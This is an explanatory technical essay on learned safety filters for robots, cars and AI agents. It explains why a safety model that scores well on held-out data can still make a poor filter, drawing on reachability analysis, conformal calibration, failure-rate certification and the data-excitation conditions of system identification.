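# Why an accurate learned safety model can still make a poor safety filter

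## What a learned safety filter does and how it is scored

A safety filter checks what another system is about to do and steps in when it predicts harm. The other system may be a robot arm, a self-driving car, a language model that shops on someone's behalf, or a website that publishes what its users post. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods used in robotics, breaks such filters into the same three parts: a monitor that judges the proposed action, an intervention that changes or replaces it, and a fallback, the safer behaviour that takes over. The *nominal policy* is whatever acts when the filter does not step in.

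Automatic emergency braking is the safety filter most people have encountered. The driver is the nominal policy, sensors and software determine whether a crash is imminent, and the fallback is to brake. Carmakers now fit these systems to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

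### From a model to a filter

Engineers can write the danger test by hand, but a learned filter uses a *safety model*, a function learned from data that predicts harm. Three kinds are common. A *cost model* estimates how much harm a single step does, such as how hard a robot vacuum cleaner's next move will knock the furniture. A *harm classifier* gives the probability that an item belongs to a harmful class, such as the chance that an email is a scam. A *safety critic* takes a state and a proposed action and predicts later harm. A critic for a car could rate "keep accelerating" as dangerous on the approach to a bend, even while the car is still in its lane.

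None of these prevents anything by itself. An email service with a scam classifier has only scores until someone adds a threshold (say, 0.9) and an action for the messages above it (moving them to the junk folder). *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the same kind of rule for a robot that plans its own movements. The robot executes a proposed action if its risk score is below the threshold, and otherwise a backup policy chooses the action. Other filters, such as those in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues), interfere less, changing the proposed action only as much as safety requires.

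Choosing the threshold means judging how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. If surgeons perform the advanced operation whenever the estimated risk is 10% or more, they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. With the same model and a threshold of 40%, they accept up to three unnecessary operations for every two on malignant tumours.

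The fallback matters at least as much, because refusing an action always leaves another in its place, even if that action is to do nothing. Refusing is often a safe fallback for a chatbot, but not for a language model that is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) makes this point against guardrails that can only block.

### Failure set and unsafe set

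Hsu and colleagues use the example of a drone flying at a wall to distinguish two easily confused sets of states. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as when the drone is touching the wall. The *unsafe set* contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, such as when the drone has not yet hit the wall but is flying too fast to turn away. The unsafe set includes the failure set and is usually larger. Many authors call it the *backward reachable set* because one finds it by working backwards from failure.

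The gap between the two sets makes filtering hard. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering angle fails to match the curve of the road for a fraction of a second. The car does not leave the road at that moment, but it may enter a state from which no steering can keep it on the road. A filter that intervenes only when the wheels cross the edge of the road acts too late to prevent this.

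A standard way to find the unsafe set is to compute a *reachability value* for each state. In the form that Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, use, it satisfies

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here s is the state (for a car, its position and speed), a is an action, and f(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. The function h is a safety margin, which is negative inside the failure set and is often the distance to the nearest obstacle. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have from s onwards if it acts as well as it can. That smallest margin occurs either now, where it is h(s), or later, where it is the value of the next state. The "max" picks the action that gives the next state the highest value, and the "min" takes the smaller of the two margins. If V(s) is negative,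 even the best sequence of actions ends in failure, so the unsafe set is the set of states where V is negative.

Once V is known, the ideal filter allows an action if the next state has a value of at least zero, and otherwise substitutes the action that leads to the highest value. Any less restrictive filter would be unsafe. But the computation needed to find V exactly grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, and a camera image has many thousands.

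Researchers therefore train a safety critic instead. Tabbara and colleagues train a network Q(s, a) to match the target (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{ h(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }. Here s′ is the state after the action, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that weighs the future against the present margin. When the critic's value for the nominal action drops below a chosen safety margin, the filter takes the action with the highest Q instead, so one network supplies both the monitor and the fallback. Other researchers train critics on a yes-or-no signal, 1 if the step ends in the failure set and 0 if not. This signal is sparser, and the critic can learn only from actual failures. Hsu and colleagues warn that a learned network lacks the guarantees of the exact V, and this holds for both kinds of critic.

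### A car that brakes too late

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to swerve. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400/10 = 40 metres.

Suppose the car now has a classifier that detects every imminent collision within 10 metres, but none beyond that, and never raises a false alarm. It scores perfectly on a test set whose label is "obstacle within 10 metres, closing fast". The filter brakes the instant the classifier fires, and over the remaining 10 metres the squared speed falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 5 × 10 = 300. The car hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s, with three quarters of its original kinetic energy.

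Let h be the gap to the obstacle in metres, counted as negative beyond its near edge. The best the car can do is brake at once, so for a gap d and speed v the reachability value is V = d − v²/10. At 50 metres V is +10 and the car can stop in time. At 10 metres h is still positive because the car hasn't reached the obstacle, but V is −30. The car entered the unsafe set at 40 metres, a second and a half before the alarm. The classifier was right about the next moment, but its alarm came too late because the car needs 40 metres to stop.

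Pandya and colleagues found the same problem in a driving simulation. They trained a monitor in the style of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to predict whether a language model's next action would lead directly to failure. As a fallback, they used a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Combining the two did not substantially raise the share of safe, successful runs, because the monitor flagged danger too late for the recovery policy to prevent failure.

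### Scores for the model

Most papers report how well the safety model predicts on labelled cases kept out of training (held-out data). Suppose a test set has 1,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the model flags 80 of the harmful ones and 90 of the harmless ones. Its *accuracy*, the share of all cases it gets right, is 89%. Its *recall* (also called sensitivity), the share of harmful cases it flags, is 80%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 10%. Accuracy is the easiest to misread, since a model that flags nothing would have 90% accuracy on this test set.

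Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) counts an unsafe episode that the model predicted to be safe as a false positive, the reverse of the usage here. Its results also show that accuracy doesn't measure how early warnings come. Under disturbances on flat ground, its critic and an existing fall predictor called SafeFall were about equally accurate (0.616 and 0.620), but the critic gave its correct warnings earlier. The paper credits these earlier warnings for the better results when the critic had to intervene.

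These three scores all depend on the threshold, but *AUROC* does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A model has good *calibration* if, for example, about one in ten of the cases it gives a 10% risk turn out to be harmful. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The tumour model has an AUROC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but with the threshold still at 10%, no patient would ever get the advanced operation. They also reject the idea that some level of AUROC makes a model useful, because AUROC doesn't account for how serious the errors are.

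### Scores for the filter

A safety filter is meant to reduce failures, so the natural way to score it is to compare the number of failures with and without it. The cleanest way to do this is with *paired runs*. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes running the same simulated scenario twice, once with the monitor and once without, and recording where the monitor prevented a failure and where it intervened unnecessarily. Because both runs start from the same conditions, a low failure count caused by easy scenarios won't be credited to the filter.

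Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, did this for robot arms in simulation, with a filter that used an exact copy of the simulator to look ahead. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm. On one set of 200 paired episodes, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%. Comparing the pairs shows that the filter made 50 unsafe episodes safe and 3 safe ones unsafe.

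A filter needs a score for *task success* as well as a failure count, because a robot that never moves has no failures. In Pandya and colleagues' comparison, the Llama Guard-style monitor with "stop" as its fallback had the lowest failure rate, but it reached the goal no more often than the unguarded agent. It avoided failures by ending the simulation before the crash, which a real car at speed cannot do. Tabbara and colleagues report both failures and task success over 50 episodes with fixed starting states. In a task where a simulated car must reach a goal past hazards, one of their filters cut the average number of violations per episode from 61 to 19, but it also cut the success rate from 100% to 24%. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the car is for. Bolla's filter reduced task success much less, from 88% to 83%.

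The third score measures how often the filter refuses actions, and it has two versions. The intervention rate is the share of all actions that the filter refuses. A high rate is not necessarily a fault, since a filter on a bad driver should intervene often. Mootz and colleagues use the share of safe actions that the filter refuses, which directly measures needless interference.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) combines these ideas into three quantities. *Safety gain* is how much safer the system becomes with the monitor, *residual hazard* is how much less safe the monitored system is than one that makes no prediction errors, and *availability cost* is how much less of its mission the system completes because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring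 Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft that made errors on about 20% of images. All the monitors combined correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

Car regulators also score the whole filter. Fleet Maintenance reports that the US standard for automatic emergency braking requires a car to avoid contact with the vehicle in front at speeds of up to 62 mph. The standard takes effect in September 2029, but *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports a proposal to delay it until 2031.

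### Why rare failures need so many trials

These are the scores that matter, but many papers report AUROC, partly because it takes less time to measure. A researcher can quickly run a classifier over a million logged cases, whereas each paired run is a full episode, and most episodes contain no failure to prevent.

Suppose a filtered system goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for p is the largest value that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time. This value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and since ln 0.05 is about −3, it is roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

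Fifty clean episodes are thus compatible with a failure rate of 6%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. These trials must be independent, and a thousand consecutive frames from one drive are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Pairing does not remove the need for many trials. If the nominal policy fails once in 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 pairs will include no failure for the filter to prevent. The 200 pairs in Bolla were informative because the unfiltered robot was unsafe in 29.5% of them.

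### The question and three answers

Researchers often choose a safety model by its score on held-out data and hope that the filter built on it will prevent failures. How well does that score predict whether the filter will prevent them, and when it predicts poorly, why? One view is that the model is still not accurate enough in the situations that matter, and that better prediction plus a safety margin will solve the problem. A second is that the data may lack *excitation*, the variation in inputs that reveals how a system responds to them. A third is that the model learns, and its developers measure, the wrong quantity, so the model can distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones without being able to identify which of the actions available in one situation is safe.

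## The view that better prediction, with a margin, is enough

If a safety filter fails because its model is wrong, the natural remedy is a more accurate model, with a safety margin to cover the remaining error. A short proof supports this view and shows where the model must be accurate and how accurate it must be.

### The margin argument

Suppose the learned reachability value V̂ differs from the true value V by at most ε at every state the filter evaluates. The filter accepts an action only if the predicted value of the next state exceeds ε. Otherwise it uses a fallback that always leads from a state outside the unsafe set to another state outside it.

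Suppose the system starts outside the unsafe set. If the filter accepts an action that leads to state s′, then V(s′) ≥ V̂(s′) − ε > 0, so s′ is outside the unsafe set. If the filter rejects the action, the fallback also leads to a state outside the unsafe set. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never enters the unsafe set and never fails.

The margin makes the filter only slightly more cautious when the model is accurate. If the next state's true value is above 2ε, its learned value is above ε, so the filter accepts the action. Needless refusals therefore happen only when the true value is between 0 and 2ε. In the braking example, V is the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. If the learned value is never off by more than 2 metres, the car brakes at most 4 metres too early, and halving the maximum error halves that distance.

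The proof uses the error in one direction only. A learned value that is too low leads to extra refusals, while one that is too high can lead to a crash. A single network that covers many obstacle layouts can err in either direction, so in rare layouts it rates some unsafe states as safe. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) therefore design and train their network so that the remaining error makes the value too low. They report markedly lower collision rates than the baselines on a quadrotor with ten state variables.

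The filter also has to predict which state an action leads to. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to errors in that prediction for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front. If the predicted state is off by at most q, and the safety measure changes by at most L per unit change in the state, a margin of L × q is enough. In the paper, L is about 1.8.

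The weakest premise concerns the fallback. Many filters fall back on the action with the highest learned value. If the learned values are off by at most ε, that action can be up to 2ε worse than the best one, because the model may underrate the best action by ε and overrate the chosen one by ε. If the filter switches to the fallback with almost no true margin left, the fallback may therefore take the system into the unsafe set.

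### Why a small average error is not enough

The proof requires a bound on the error at every state the filter encounters (a *uniform* bound), but training usually minimises the average error. Suppose a test set for the braking car has 10,000 states, 100 of them close calls. The learned value is 10 metres too high in ten of the close calls and exact everywhere else. The average error is then 1 centimetre.

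In one of those ten states, the car is doing 20 m/s at 33 metres from the obstacle. The true value is −7 and the learned value is +3, so a filter with a 2-metre margin lets the car get there. Even if the car then brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. How often the car crashes this way depends on how often it enters such states, which the test average doesn't measure. A policy that searches for actions the model rates highly may enter them more often.

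A uniform bound on the error is possible in small systems. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, train a network to satisfy the differential equation that defines V in continuous time. A solver then searches the whole state space for a point where the network violates the equation by more than a set tolerance. If it finds one, they retrain the network around that point and search again. Once the solver proves that no such point exists, the learned value is within a known ε of the true one everywhere. They also penalise the largest error in each training batch, because the average error can be low even when some regions have high error. But their worked example is a point moving along a line, whose state is only a position and a speed, and the solver's search takes a lot of computation.

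For larger systems, researchers estimate the margin by sampling. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) defines the correction as the highest learned value of any starting state from which the learned policy fails. Raising the threshold to that level excludes all such states. No one can test every state, so the method uses a sample to bound the correction with high confidence. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set a similar correction, which bounds the probability that a state above the corrected level is unsafe. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the proof, since a small share of the accepted states may still be unsafe.

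### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* sets a filter's threshold from held-out cases so that the miss rate stays below a chosen level δ. It works with any model, however poor. Mootz and colleagues use it for a simulated ball that has to cross a maze without touching the walls or a block. A hazard is an action after which the ball hits something, even if it brakes immediately afterwards. The procedure has four steps:

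1. Finish training the safety model, and don't change it afterwards.
2. Collect n hazards that played no part in training, and compute the model's risk score for each. Mootz and colleagues took one from each of 598 episodes.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let k be δ(n + 1), rounded down. With δ = 0.02 and n = 598, k is 11.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at least that much.

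Suppose the scores of a new hazard and the n old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 scores are equally likely. The new hazard is then equally likely to have any rank. The filter accepts it only if it ranks among the k lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), which here is 11/599, or 1.8%. This guarantee holds for poor and good models alike, but a filter with a poor model usually refuses more safe actions. To guarantee a miss rate of at most δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 old hazards, which is 49 for 2% and 9,999 for one in 10,000.

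*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the same idea to a robot that might spill a bottle. If new trajectories are exchangeable with the old ones, the chance of accepting a short sequence of actions that causes a spill is at most the chosen level.

These bounds concern real outcomes, since a simulator or a recorded trial determines what counts as a hazard. But they are averages over all hazards. In Mootz and colleagues' tests, all three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, in line with the bound, but one accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused because its input no longer reflected where the block was. The bound also covers only the random actions in the data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's proposed actions for future work.

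### How misses add up

A low bound on the chance of missing each hazard can still allow a high chance of missing at least one over a whole period of use. If a filter misses 2% of hazards and encounters 50 independent ones, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Lowering that chance to 5% means missing only about one hazard in 1,000. That requires at least 975 held-out hazards and makes the filter more restrictive. When Mootz and colleagues lowered δ from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 16% to 28% for their best filter and from 30% to 67% for the filter that no longer tracked the block.

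In practice, prediction errors larger than the margin are rarely independent, as Zhou and colleagues found with their cruise control. They set a threshold meant to cover the prediction error on 90% of single steps, and it covered 97% of new steps. But the error stayed below the threshold for the whole episode in only 47.5% of 100-step episodes and in none of the 500-step episodes.

The main reason is the difference in driving conditions, rather than an accumulation of chance errors. The single steps came from cruising with random actions, whereas in the episodes the car in front braked hard. The predictor treated that car's speed as constant. About 97% of the excess errors occurred while the car was changing speed, and under hard braking the largest were more than four times the threshold.

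An error above the threshold does not always cause an accident, and the filter still kept a safe distance throughout 79% of the 500-step episodes. In a separate comparison of 2,400 paired episodes, adding the margin raised the share of safe episodes from 83.0% to 87.6%, with 110 episodes improving and one getting worse. In the main comparison, also of 2,400 episodes, a filter with no conformal calibration did better still, with 99% of its episodes safe. It used barrier functions that let the safety measure shrink by at most 20% per step.

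### The filter changes the states it meets

Exchangeability is hard to maintain in closed loop because the threshold affects which states the system visits. Suppose engineers record a robot's trips with one threshold, calibrate on those trips, and install a stricter threshold. The fallback now takes over earlier and more often, and the robot visits places it seldom reached on the recorded trips. Recalibrating on new trips gives another threshold, which changes the trips again. Zhou and colleagues note that a filter changed using episode data needs fresh calibration or a separate bound on the change.

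They also prove such a bound for single steps. If the distribution of errors in use differs from the one in calibration by at most some amount (in total variation distance), coverage falls by at most that amount. For example, a difference of 0.15 reduces a 90% guarantee to 75%. But they did not estimate the difference in their experiments, so the guaranteed coverage there can't be calculated.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, November 2025) is the most direct test of how much this matters. The researchers trained five value networks, differing only in their random starting weights, for a simulated car that overtakes another while a third approaches. At each of 10,000 calibration states, they compared the learned value with the value that the learned safe policy actually achieved from there. They then subtracted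 a high quantile of the overestimates from every prediction, which is the margin argument with a calibrated ε.

Violations did not fall steadily as the coverage level rose, even though higher coverage means a larger margin. Tabbara and colleagues suggest two causes. One is the small sample of 50 trials per setting. The other is that the safe policy had trained on trips where it took over just before the unsafe set, whereas a large margin makes it take over far from any danger, in states it rarely encountered in training.

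At 94% coverage, the five filters had violation rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22%, compared with 46% for the unfiltered car. The worst filter also had the largest margin, and Tabbara and colleagues say this margin caused its violations by making the filter hand over to the safe policy too often. But a large margin also indicates a poor model, because it comes from large overestimates. Ranking the five networks by overestimate gives the same order as ranking them by violations, as the accuracy view predicts. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but it does show that a calibrated margin did not make the worst network as safe as the best.

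Some methods try to allow for the shift in advance. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) chooses thresholds for groups of robots whose margins affect one another's behaviour, so that the thresholds stay valid under a limited change in the distribution. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead reweights records from an old policy known to be safe. If a new policy would take some action three times as often as the old one, any harm recorded for that action counts three times. A cap on this ratio keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for its expected harm to stay below a chosen level.

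This bound applies to true harm. It requires the exact probability of each action under both policies, and the environment must respond as it did before. Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on tasks such as designing biological molecules, where the policy is a generative model and these probabilities are available.

### Thresholds that adapt during use

Another response is to stop assuming that new cases resemble old ones and adjust the threshold as the system runs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do this after every step. Their filter compares the critic's value for the last action with a target computed from the state that followed. If the critic overestimated by more than the current margin, the step counts as an error. The filter then updates its working miss rate:

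αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower αₜ means a larger margin. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01. Four steps without an error therefore offset one error, so the long-run error rate settles at one in five. This holds for any sequence of states, including one the filter has altered. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the error rate over 600 steps is within three percentage points of the target.

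The guarantee is that, in the long run, the nominal policy's action leads to a state whose *learned* value is below the required level in at most a fraction α of steps. If the learned value is wrong for a state, a crash there might not count as an error. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft rather than hard, and it doesn't cover the fallback.

Their results have the same limitation. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the adaptive filter reduced the average number of violations from 140 with a fixed threshold to 36. With the adaptive filter, the car reached 1.2 goals per run, about as many as with the fixed threshold, compared with 5.9 with no filter. A violation here is a step on which the learned value was negative, so the table does not show how many collisions the filter prevented.

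### Margins based on observed prediction errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how a filter of this kind can miss real danger. In its simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Huriot and colleagues' error score stayed at zero for several steps afterward, and the car crashed. The critic had learned from a *world model*, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change. The target used to check the critic came from the same learned values, so the two could match while both were wrong.

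At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the distance between the state the world model predicted and the state inferred from the new camera image. Recent distances set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then searches the ball for the state with the lowest learned value and bases its decision on that value. In the slippery zone, the prediction errors jumped, the ball grew, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

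The theorem behind this method bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Apart from a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, the bound is 30% of steps with 95% confidence for the settings used on their simulated robot arm, and 45% with 75% confidence for those used on their real arm. Neither figure bounds failures, because the learned value of the true state can be wrong even when that state is inside the ball. Cao and Bansal say that the method offers no formal safety guarantee, and that filtering can break the exchangeability the theorem assumes if the calibration data contain no recovery actions.

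Their experiments do count real failures, and the method did well by that measure. The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With an unaltered world model, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When the researchers disturbed the world model, a rival filter that treats all unfamiliar states as unsafe had fewer failures than the new one, but it often stalled.

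The tests on the real arm, which had to throw a tomato into a bin, replayed recorded trajectories with each filter. When the camera images arrived late, the best rival rescued half as many of the failing throws as the paper's own filter. These replays tested less of the feedback between a filter and the states it is applied to than the simulation did.

### Certifying the filtered system

A more direct way to deal with the shift is to finish the filter first and then measure how often the resulting system fails. In a second phase of their study, Tabbara and colleagues run the finished filter from fresh starting states and count the runs that enter the failure set. After k failures in N runs, the probability that a new run is safe is at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over possible samples. The five networks, when combined, had two failures in 50 runs, which gives a bound of 94%. This bound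 covers true failures, but only for that filter and for starting states drawn in the same way.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) applies the method to a car that has to predict what a person crossing the road will do. The filter continually estimates whether the person is walking or riding a Segway and where they are headed, and it guards only against movements that fit the likely possibilities. A wrong estimate can therefore cause a crash even if the rest of the filter works.

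Hu simulated 20,000 encounters of 10 seconds each, against an opponent trained to cause trouble. The car collided or left the road in 438 of them, which certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34%. The guess was wrong in 475 encounters, and 338 of those ended in failure. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the guess would be right, and certified only the starts the classifier accepted. It rejected about 5% of starts, failures fell to 107 in 20,000, and the certified rate rose to 99.21%.

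This bound covers true failures over the whole 10 seconds, so it already includes those caused by misses within an encounter. But the risk still adds up across encounters. At the certified limit of 0.79% per encounter, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent encounters is about 55%.

The certificate holds for one fixed opponent in simulation. The simulated runs include the filter's effect on the car's own path, but Hu assumes that filtering changes nothing else about the encounters. Real pedestrians may react to a car that brakes unexpectedly. The certificate is also based on runs of the filter, not on the learned value's accuracy on held-out data. If engineers change the threshold or the nominal policy, they need new runs.

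## The view that the training data decide

A safety filter has to judge actions that the system never took during data collection. If nothing in the training data shows what those actions lead to, a model can fit every record perfectly and still be wrong about them. A larger network or longer training won't fix this, because the model already fits the data. Fixing it requires new data in which the inputs vary. The problem occurs even in a system with one state variable, one input and no noise.

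### A log that hides a parameter

Let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and u a steering correction. The next position is

x′ = ax + bu,

where a determines how the offset develops without steering and b how strongly steering changes it. Suppose the true values are a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, so an uncorrected offset grows by 10% at each step. The car must stay within |x| ≤ 1. Its present controller always applies u = −1.2x, which gives x′ = 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, so the offset halves at each step.

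An engineer logs many drives and fits a and b to them. Every record has u = −1.2x and x′ = 0.5x, so any pair of values with a − 1.2b = 0.5 fits exactly. One such pair is a = 0.2 and b = −0.25, since 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. This model also has zero error on held-out drives with the same controller.

Now a different nominal policy takes over and proposes u = 0.2 at x = 1. The true next position is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, which is outside the limit, but the model predicts 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the filter approves the action. At x = 1, the car stays within the limit only if u is between −4.2 and −0.2, but the model predicts that any u between −3.2 and 4.8 is safe.

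The model also has the sign of the steering effect wrong, so the fallback steers the car the wrong way. Suppose the fallback picks the correction that the model predicts will bring the car to the centre. That correction is u = 0.8x, but the true result is x′ = 1.1x + 0.4x = 1.5x, so each intervention moves the car 50% farther from the centre.

A calibrated margin doesn't help here. The model's error is 0.9x + 0.75u = 0.75(u + 1.2x), which is 0.75 times the gap between the proposed action and the one the old controller would have taken. That gap is always zero in the logged data, so a margin based on held-out prediction errors, like the one Zhou and colleagues used for cruise control, would also be zero, however many drives the engineer recorded.

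### Excitation and the rank condition

Data collected under feedback do not reveal b because the controller ties the input to the state. Whenever x is 1, u is −1.2, so the data contain only their combined effect. Similarly, with a good thermostat, the heater works hardest on the coldest days while the indoor temperature barely changes. Someone who looked only at heater power and indoor temperature might conclude that the heater does nothing.

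One can check for this problem by writing the logged states in one row and the inputs in another. The data determine a and b if and only if neither row is a multiple of the other. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version for noise-free data from a linear system with n state variables and m inputs. The stacked table must have rank n + m, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. The steering log has rank 1 but needs rank 2.

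Adding one different action to the data is enough to determine a and b. If the car applies u = 0 once at x = 1, the next position is 1.1, so a = 1.1 and b = (1.1 − 0.5)/1.2 = 0.5. A few drives with another controller would also work. With u = −x, the offset follows x′ = 0.6x, so a − b = 0.6. Only a = 1.1 and b = 0.5 satisfy both this equation and a − 1.2b = 0.5.

Variation of this kind is called *excitation*. With noisy data one unusual action is not enough, and the variation has to continue as the log grows, which is *persistent excitation*. A common way to define it uses the matrix Γ, the average over the log of

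[ x²  xu ; xu  u² ].

The smallest eigenvalue of Γ measures how much the pairs (x, u) vary in the direction in which they vary least. The data are persistently exciting if this eigenvalue stays above some fixed positive number however long the log becomes. In the steering log, the eigenvalue is zero because the pairs do not vary in the direction (1.2, 1). The true and false models differ by (0.9, 0.75), which points in the same direction.

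For noise-free data, engineers often state a condition on the inputs alone. A single input sequence is persistently exciting of order k if the sequence and its first k − 1 time-shifted copies are linearly independent. If the input of a linear system can influence every part of the state, persistent excitation of order n + 1 guarantees the rank condition. In the steering log, each input is half the one before, so the shifted copy is a multiple of the original and the inputs are not persistently exciting even of order 2.

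The simplest remedy is to add random jitter to the controller's actions. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) states that a small amount of white noise is enough to satisfy the eigenvalue condition in a linear system. But when the jitter is small, estimating b accurately takes a lot of data. The standard error of b is about σ/(s√T), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the state, s is that of the jitter and T is the number of steps. If σ and s are both 0.1, the error falls to 0.1 after 100 steps. If s is 0.01 instead, reaching the same error takes 10,000 steps.

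### Experiments designed for a use

Jitter treats all directions alike, although some parameters may matter much more than others. *Input design* is the choice of an experiment's inputs so that its data serve a purpose, and control engineers have studied it for more than fifty years. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues trace its history in *Optimal Experiment Design for Open and Closed-Loop System Identification*. In the 1970s most researchers wanted precise parameter estimates overall. If P is the covariance matrix of the estimates, an *A-optimal* design minimises its trace, the sum of the variances, and other designs minimise its determinant or largest eigenvalue. An *L-optimal* design minimises tr(WP), where the matrix W gives some errors more weight than others.

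In 1986 Gevers and Ljung instead asked which experiment leads to the best controller. They studied minimum-variance control, which keeps a system's output as steady as possible, however much control effort this takes. They found that it is best to collect the data while the ideal minimum-variance controller is running. Until then, as Gevers and colleagues recall, engineers had done everything they could to avoid closed-loop experiments, in which a controller is running. Gevers and Ljung also found that a stronger external test signal made the model more accurate but did not improve the controller.

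The steering example explains this, although it seems to contradict it because feedback hid the parameter there. The minimum-variance controller for the car is u = −(a/b)x = −2.2x, which cancels the whole offset in one step. When that controller is running, the next position contains only noise, so the data show that a − 2.2b = 0, and therefore a/b = 2.2. The data don't determine a and b separately, but the controller needs only their ratio.

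A filter needs the correct values of a and b, because it has to predict the next position. The values a = −0.55 and b = −0.25 also have a ratio of 2.2, so they lead to the same, correct controller. But for u = 0.2 at x = 1 they predict a next position of −0.6, and a filter using them would approve an action that takes the car to 1.2.

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, extended the 1986 result to other kinds of control. They compared two loops driven by the same signals, one with the ideal controller and one with the controller designed from the estimated model, and took the variance of the difference in output as the loss. A closed-loop experiment minimises this loss. For minimum-variance control and model-reference control, which makes a system imitate a chosen response, the best controller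 to run during the experiment is again the ideal one.

Nobody has the ideal controller before the experiment, so the analysis also covers a practical version. The engineer collects some data in open loop, designs a controller from them, and collects the rest with that controller running. With enough data, and a large enough share of it from the second stage, this two-stage method always beats using the same amount of open-loop data.

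The result requires the true system to be among the candidate models, so that all error comes from noise. It also requires the controller to depend smoothly, frequency by frequency, on both the system model and the disturbance model. Some common design methods do not meet this second condition. If the design ignores the disturbance model, a stronger test signal does improve the controller. Even when the conditions hold, the controller's performance is only approximately independent of signal strength. In a simulation with 1,000 data points and the ideal controller running, cutting the test signal's power to a tenth roughly doubled the loss, from 0.0014 to 0.0029.

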